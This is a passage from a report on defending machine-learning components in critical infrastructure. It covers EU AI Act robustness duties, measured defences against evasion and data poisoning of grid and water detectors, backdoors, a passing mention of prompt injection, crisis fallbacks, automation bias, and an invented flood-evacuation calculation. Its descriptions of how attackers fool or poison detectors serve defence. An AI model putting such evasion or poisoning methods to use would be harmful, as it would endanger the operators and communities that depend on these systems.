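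Another exclusion could affect water plants. Recital 55 of the Act, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, leaves out components intended solely for cybersecurity. A machine-learning model sold to monitor water pressure would have to meet the requirements, but a similar model sold to detect hackers might not, even though an intruder has more reason to fool it.

An emergency-call model like the one in Copenhagen would be high-risk because it helps the dispatcher judge how serious a call is. Transcription software would not be, because the European Commission considers that it helps the call taker without evaluating the call. That reasoning is weaker for translated calls, which the Commission's emergency examples don't include. However, the Commission treats real-time translation for transport staff as high-risk because they need to understand drivers and passengers to run services safely.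 The same argument seems to apply to a dispatcher who can't understand the caller.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including poisoning of the training data, tampering with pretrained components (such as planting backdoors), inputs designed to cause mistakes (evasion), and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but planted text could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later training.

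The article doesn't specify how strong an attack a system must withstand. A provider could test a water-pressure model against an attacker who controls one sensor or against one who controls all of them, and get very different results. Technical standards are meant to supply more detail, but they are late.

The Omnibus also confirmed that a high-risk AI system automatically satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law that sets security requirements for products with digital elements. According to the European Union, this applies only as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. Ordinary security measures such as encryption and updates don't stop evasion attacks, so whether this route protects against them will depend largely on how closely anyone checks that declaration.

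The Act makes some of the terms that CISA and its partners tell operators to negotiate legally binding. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. If another company turns an existing product into a high-risk system, the original provider must share its documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties subject to fines.

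### Starting late, and not for everyone

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure and emergency systems described above, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market before the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, not just individual units, so a vendor that sells one pressure-monitoring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended for private utilities have no such deadline. The 2030 deadline should cover systems in publicly run emergency call centres.

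Infrastructure equipment can stay in use for decades, so exempt systems could remain common for a long time. The rule may also discourage improvements, because a vendor that redesigns an old detector to make it harder to fool may lose the exemption and have to bring the whole system up to the new requirements.

### What technical defences achieve

Operators and providers still have to choose defences that work. The table compares results from the studies described earlier.

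| Defence | Measured result | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a single grid detector (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor) | Caught none of the attacks designed to evade it | Extra training, and usually some accuracy | Evasion by someone who knows the detector; poisoning |
| Ten grid detectors that vote, six of them adversarially trained (same study) | Caught 94.2% of evasive attacks | About an hour to build each set | Evasion by someone who learns the new detectors; poisoning during retraining |
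| Check on the variance of weather data (Imgrund and colleagues) | Caught at most 3.1% of attacks | Little computation | Nearly all small, well-chosen changes |
| Check of readings against the power equations (Islam and colleagues) | Cut one older attack's evasion rate from 90% to 12%, but a newer attack still evaded the best detector 73.8% of the time | An accurate model of the grid | False readings that fit the equations |
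| Meters outside the attacker's control (Xia) | Approved 3.1% of unsafe requests; a revised version approved 20% under the strongest attack | The original version rejected 22% of safe requests | Falsified meters |
| Two water-plant detectors side by side (Kravchik and colleagues) | Raised the poisoned samples needed for one attack from 8 or fewer to 62 | A second detector to train and run | Slower poisoning; evasion |

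The attackers in these studies had different knowledge and access, so we can't rank the defences from these results. Still, re-examining data that the attacker has shaped seems to achieve little against a careful attack. Xia's meters helped because they supplied information from another source, as did the check against official approval records, which stopped every attack on the network agents.

Certified robustness offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. The toy alarm from the start of this report, which gives a real fault a score of 6 and sounds above 0, shows how it works. If an attacker can change each of its 1,000 inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the score can change by no more than

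$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{1000} |w_i| = 1000\,\epsilon.$$

The alarm is therefore guaranteed to sound for this fault if $\epsilon$ is below 0.006, whatever the attacker knows. But the attack in the example changed each input by 0.01, so the guarantee would cover it only if the operator lowered the threshold and accepted more false alarms.

The calculation is much harder for a neural network. Some methods compute a conservative limit, which may be far below what the network can withstand. Others run the network many times on noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer, which multiplies the computation required. Most published guarantees concern images, and a limit on pixel changes gives little assurance against false readings that follow the physics of a plant.

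Guarantees of this kind also don't cover poisoning, because the attacker has changed the model before anyone calculates the limit. They don't prevent someone from copying the model through its outputs. They are also a poor fit for prompt injection, because the attacker plants text, which has no obvious equivalent of changing a reading by 0.01.

An operator can sometimes strengthen a guarantee without changing the model. If separate networks limit the attacker to 100 of the toy alarm's inputs, the score can change by at most $100\,\epsilon$. The alarm then withstands changes of up to 0.06 per input, ten times as much as before, with no loss of accuracy and no extra false alarms. The company with the generators could do this by putting some of its vibration sensors on a separate network, provided the attacker can't get into both networks.

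## Running learned components during a crisis

An operator can spend months choosing a model and its connections, but may have an hour during a flood, a heat wave or a war to decide whether to keep trusting it. That decision is much easier with a fallback, a manual or non-learned procedure that takes over when a learned component fails or people distrust it.

### What a crisis changes

A crisis produces inputs unlike the training data. A river model receives rainfall totals higher than any in its records, and a water plant's alarm receives readings from unusually muddy water. At the same time, floods sweep away gauges, and power cuts disable sensors and radio links. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes how overnight rain in July 2025 raised the Guadalupe River in Texas from low flow to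 a destructive crest within hours, along a branch that nobody monitored.

People also have little time to check anything. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that crisis decisions often rest on incomplete or unreliable information, and that decision-makers rarely use AI openly when making them. Unofficial use is harder to detect. For example, a tired duty officer who pastes 300 field reports into a chatbot has added a learned component that nobody reviewed.

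Soden, Wagenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Ethics, Fairness, and Bias Seriously in Machine Learning*, urged disaster agencies to assess the threats from every new use of machine learning. They were mainly concerned with bias, privacy and the loss of expert judgement, but the advice also applies to security. Nobody can do a full assessment during a flood, so an agency would need to approve a short list of tools beforehand.

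Attackers can time an attack using public weather forecasts, which show days ahead when a town will depend most on its river model. A false river forecast does more harm then than in dry weather, and staff will have several explanations for it other than an attack.

### Why an attack can look like an honest failure

Many learned river models are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence of weather data and keep a running memory of conditions such as how wet the ground is. In a common design, the network calculates the river's flow $Q$ from internal values $h_i$ that always lie between −1 and 1:

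$$Q = b + \sum_i w_i h_i \;\le\; b + \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If $b$ is 100 and the sizes of the weights add up to 400, the model can't predict more than 500 cubic metres per second, however hard it rains. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, found that an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss river basins had a prediction limit well below the most extreme values in its training data. They attribute this partly to the network's gates, which control what enters and leaves its memory.

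The choice of training data can also determine whether a model works in a crisis. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) tested a learned river model on the 2011 Mississippi flood. One version severely underpredicted the peak and became unstable because developers had set aside some data for validation, as is routine. Another version, whose training data included a major flood from 2008, followed the 2011 flood reasonably well.

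Deliberate attacks on river forecasts have so far had smaller effects. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), stealthy input changes raised a model's average error on river-flow data by 14%, from 10.62 to 12.06. The same kind of attack raised the error on San Francisco traffic data almost sixfold. These attacks were designed to maximize forecast error, not to hide a particular flood, so the results don't show what a more specific attack could do.

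A forecaster who sees a suspiciously low forecast during record rain can't tell from the forecast alone whether someone has tampered with it. Comparing the rain data that reached the model with the weather service's original provides more evidence. If they match, the model is probably failing because it can't handle the conditions. If they differ, someone may have altered the data, or a damaged link may have corrupted them. Matching data don't rule out an attack, because an intruder could have tampered with the weather service's copy or the model itself.

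The same confusion can arise at a water plant, where a storm may set off the anomaly detector by changing the river water. An intruder who acts during the storm can expect the operators to blame the weather for any alarms.

### Before: lists, limits and rehearsals

CISA and its partners, who suggested most of the proposed preparations, tell operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. Knowing what relies on each component matters most in an emergency. For example, a grid operator who withdraws a demand forecast needs to know which other programs will stop working or keep using an old forecast.

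The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but they let each operator choose the numbers. A flood service could stop relying on its learned forecast when rainfall exceeds anything in the training data, or when the forecast and a gauge differ by more than 50 centimetres. If the model has a ceiling that can be calculated, like the one above, the service can also set a threshold safely below it.

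*Community HydroAgent* (2026) suggests that software could help decide when to use a physics-based simulation, when to apply a learned correction and when to ask an expert. Its workflow would include a language model, so the choice of fallback could depend on a learned component. A fixed rule is cruder, but it avoids the risk of an attacker influencing that choice through text given to the model.

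A fallback is worth using only if it does better than the model it replaces. Yang and colleagues compared the National Water Model, the conventional US system, with LSTM-TRoute, a learned system, on floods severe enough to be expected at most once in 50 years. Their results imply that the National Water Model predicted both the peak's size within 20% and its timing within three hours for nearly twice as many of these floods as LSTM-TRoute did.

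But LSTM-TRoute also did worse on river flow in general, so this doesn't prove that conventional models are better in a crisis. In smaller basins, another learned model, MTS-LSTM, was more accurate overall than the National Water Model, but it still misjudged peaks rarer than once in 100 years by a median of 59.4%. Yang and colleagues' model, which combines learning with equations for water flow, cut that error by about a third, though the two models used different weather data. The National Water Model also had a median error of seven to eight hours in the timing of peaks, which is a serious weakness when a river rises overnight.

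Staff must also be able to use the fallback. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The Copenhagen dispatchers coped when their cardiac-arrest model was out of service, but they had never depended on it. A town that has used a learned forecast for ten years may find it harder to work without one.

Exercises can reveal such problems. CISA has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other governments, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In the first, a four-hour exercise, participants worked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information between organizations, according to CISA's press release.

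In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. This can show whether they know whom to call, but not whether the night shift can run a pump by hand. An operator could test how well staff work without a model by switching it off unannounced on a quiet night and timing how long they take to produce a forecast.

### During: freezing, checking and switching off

When a crisis starts, operators should freeze model updates, leaving each model's parameters unchanged while still giving it the latest readings. The argument for this comes mainly from the poisoning experiments described earlier, in which repeated retraining taught a detector to accept false readings. CISA and its partners generally advise operators to keep updating models with new data, but in a crisis that data may be false, and staff are too busy to inspect it. Operators can retrain the model on data from the crisis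 later, once someone has checked the records.

Operators also need an independent source to check the model against, as the agencies advise. There is some evidence that this works. Meters outside the attacker's control caught most unsafe requests in Xia's grid experiment, and Network Rail's inspectors found that the bridge in Lancaster was sound.

Two sources that share equipment are much less useful than two that fail independently. Suppose each of two river gauges fails on 10% of stormy nights. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on only 1% of those nights. If half of each gauge's failures come from a shared radio link, both fail on at least 5%.

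Crisis teams should record where each report came from, when it arrived and whether the sender saw the event in person. The NSA and its partners recommend tracking the origin of data used in AI systems. The same practice helps with reports from the public, because a team can then count twenty posts of one photograph as a single report. No one seems to have measured how much this helps under pressure.

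Emergencies also create pressure to open the network. A vendor may offer to log in and repair the model, or a neighbouring agency may ask for a copy of the data feed. In the trade magazine POWER, Siemens Energy executive Leo Simonovich recommends least privilege. His company works in industrial security, but this is standard advice. In a crisis, least privilege could mean accounts that expire after a few hours.

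Somebody on duty must have the authority to switch the model off. CISA and its partners call for clear roles and procedures but don't say who should have this authority. If the duty forecaster has to wake a manager and then call the vendor, the decision may come too late. An attacker might also pose as the vendor and ask staff to switch off a model that is working properly, so staff should check such requests by calling the vendor back on a number they already have.

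Operators who switch to the fallback can keep the learned component running on a separate screen, which preserves its outputs for the investigation and shows whether it recovers.

### Would people overrule the model?

These plans assume that someone will notice a bad output and act on their doubt. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. Experiments have not consistently shown that time pressure makes this bias worse.

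In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of a clinical threshold, and an expert who had been on the correct side in the first round switched to the wrong side too.

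This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The countdown seemed to make the mistakes bigger, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, though both groups are small.

The 7% figure is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate among cases where the AI could mislead someone must be higher. However, the experts never repeated the task without AI, and some might have changed their answers anyway. The AI also corrected 29 mistakes and reduced the average error overall.

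Emergency clinicians were harder to mislead. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians watched simulated trauma cases and had about two minutes to decide on treatment. A quarter of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong, but the clinicians' accuracy did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians had chosen the correct answer 31 times before a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer in only two of those cases.

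The clinicians were nearly as reluctant to accept good advice. They chose 66 wrong answers before seeing a correct recommendation, and kept 51 of them afterward. People who ignore a compromised model may also ignore a sound one, as the dispatchers in Copenhagen often did.

The timing of the advice may explain part of the difference. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate while they were judging the image, whereas many clinicians had decided before the recommendation arrived. Two earlier experiments described in the trauma study also suggest that hurried people stick with whichever came first, the AI's prediction or their own decision. A flood forecaster could therefore write down a rough estimate before opening the learned forecast. This should make a false forecast less persuasive, but it could also weaken the influence of a correct one.

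Expertise probably reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the AI's answers.

Effort also affects whether people correct a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a forecaster has to fill in a two-page form to overrule the model, a service should expect fewer corrections during a night shift.

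### After: logs, backups and shared findings

Before anyone restarts the system, operators should save a copy of the model and the input and output logs that CISA and its partners recommend. Investigators will need both to replay the night's data, which they can also compare with the weather service's originals.

The agencies also advise operators to keep a known good state to restore the system from, and Simonovich recommends making regular copies of known-safe states before a crisis. Because poisoning can take weeks, even a recent copy may already be tampered with. If an attacker began three weeks ago and the only backup is a week old, restoring it brings back the tampered model. Operators need copies from several dates and a set of trusted test cases to run on each.

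CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook describes how organizations can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. They should agree on contacts in advance. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's first message went to an address meant for tips from the public. Operators should also share failures that no attacker caused. If one town discovers that its river model can't predict flows above 500 cubic metres per second, every other town that uses the model needs to know.

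### A flood, hour by hour

The town and all the figures in this example are invented. A flood wall protects the town up to a river level of 5 metres. The duty forecaster has a learned forecast, a conventional river model, a gauge in the town and another at a bridge upstream. Evacuating the town takes about two hours, and the road out will flood at about midnight.

**6 p.m.** Heavy rain is falling. The learned model predicts a peak of 4.2 metres at 4 a.m. The forecaster freezes updates and starts a record of incoming reports.

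At 8 p.m., the bridge gauge reads 70 centimetres above the learned model's prediction for that hour. The conventional model now predicts a peak of 5.3 metres. The flood may be outside the range of the learned model's training data, someone may have altered the model's rain data, or the gauge may be wrong. Operators can't use the conventional model to find out which, because it depends on the same gauge.

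The forecaster doesn't yet need to know whether a low forecast is an attack or an honest mistake, because the town floods either way. What matters is the chance $p$ that the learned forecast is badly wrong and the river will top the wall. Assume that this happens in 2% of such storms, and that a gap this large appears in 80% of those storms but also in 10% of storms when the forecast is sound. Then

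$$p = \frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 14\%.$$

Following the fallback means evacuating, which costs $2 million. Following the learned forecast means staying put, and if the forecast is wrong, the town loses $40 million that an 8 p.m. evacuation would have saved. The forecaster can also send someone to read the painted scale on the bridge. If the check takes half an hour and confirms the danger, the delay costs $3 million.

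**8.30 p.m.** The observer finds the road to the bridge under water. Half an hour later, the bridge gauge stops transmitting. A photograph online seems to show water over the bridge, but nobody knows who took it. The model's vendor offers to log in and install an update. The forecaster declines because a change that nobody has checked could make matters worse now.

**At 10 p.m.**, two hours remain before the road floods. An evacuation can now save $30 million, down from $40 million, and another half-hour's delay would cost $15 million. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, still assuming $p$ is 14%.

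| Choice | 8 p.m. | 10 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the learned forecast | $5.6 million | $4.2 million |
| Evacuate at once | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Check for half an hour, then decide | $0.7 million | $2.4 million |

The best choice at 8 p.m. was to check, but by 10 p.m. it is to evacuate, even though the forecaster still doesn't know what is wrong. If the rain has by now exceeded anything in the model's training data, $p$ should be higher than 14%, which strengthens the case for evacuating.

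**4 a.m.** The river may peak at 4.3 metres, and people will complain that the town evacuated for nothing. On these assumptions the decision was still right, because the river would top the wall on about one such night in seven. Seven evacuations would cost $14 million, while evacuating on the one bad night would save $30 million.

The next day, investigators compare the rain data and inspect the gauge. Until they finish, the town keeps the learned model out of its decisions, and nobody adds the night's records to the training data.

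The result depends heavily on how often the gauge and a sound forecast disagree. If large gaps appear between them in 30% of storms instead of 10%, $p$ falls to about 5%. Evacuating at 10 p.m. would then cost $2 million to avoid an expected loss of about $1.5 million, so the town should not evacuate then. The forecaster can't work out the rate of large gaps during a flood, but the town could calculate it beforehand from its records of ordinary storms.

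An attacker could also exploit a town that evacuates readily. Someone who falsifies the bridge gauge can make the town abandon a sound forecast and spend $2 million on a needless evacuation, and after a few false alarms some residents may refuse to leave. Raising the threshold for evacuation would reduce this risk but make it easier to hide a real flood. A second gauge at the bridge, with its own power supply and radio link, would help against both attacks and would keep working after the road closed, unless the flood reached it.
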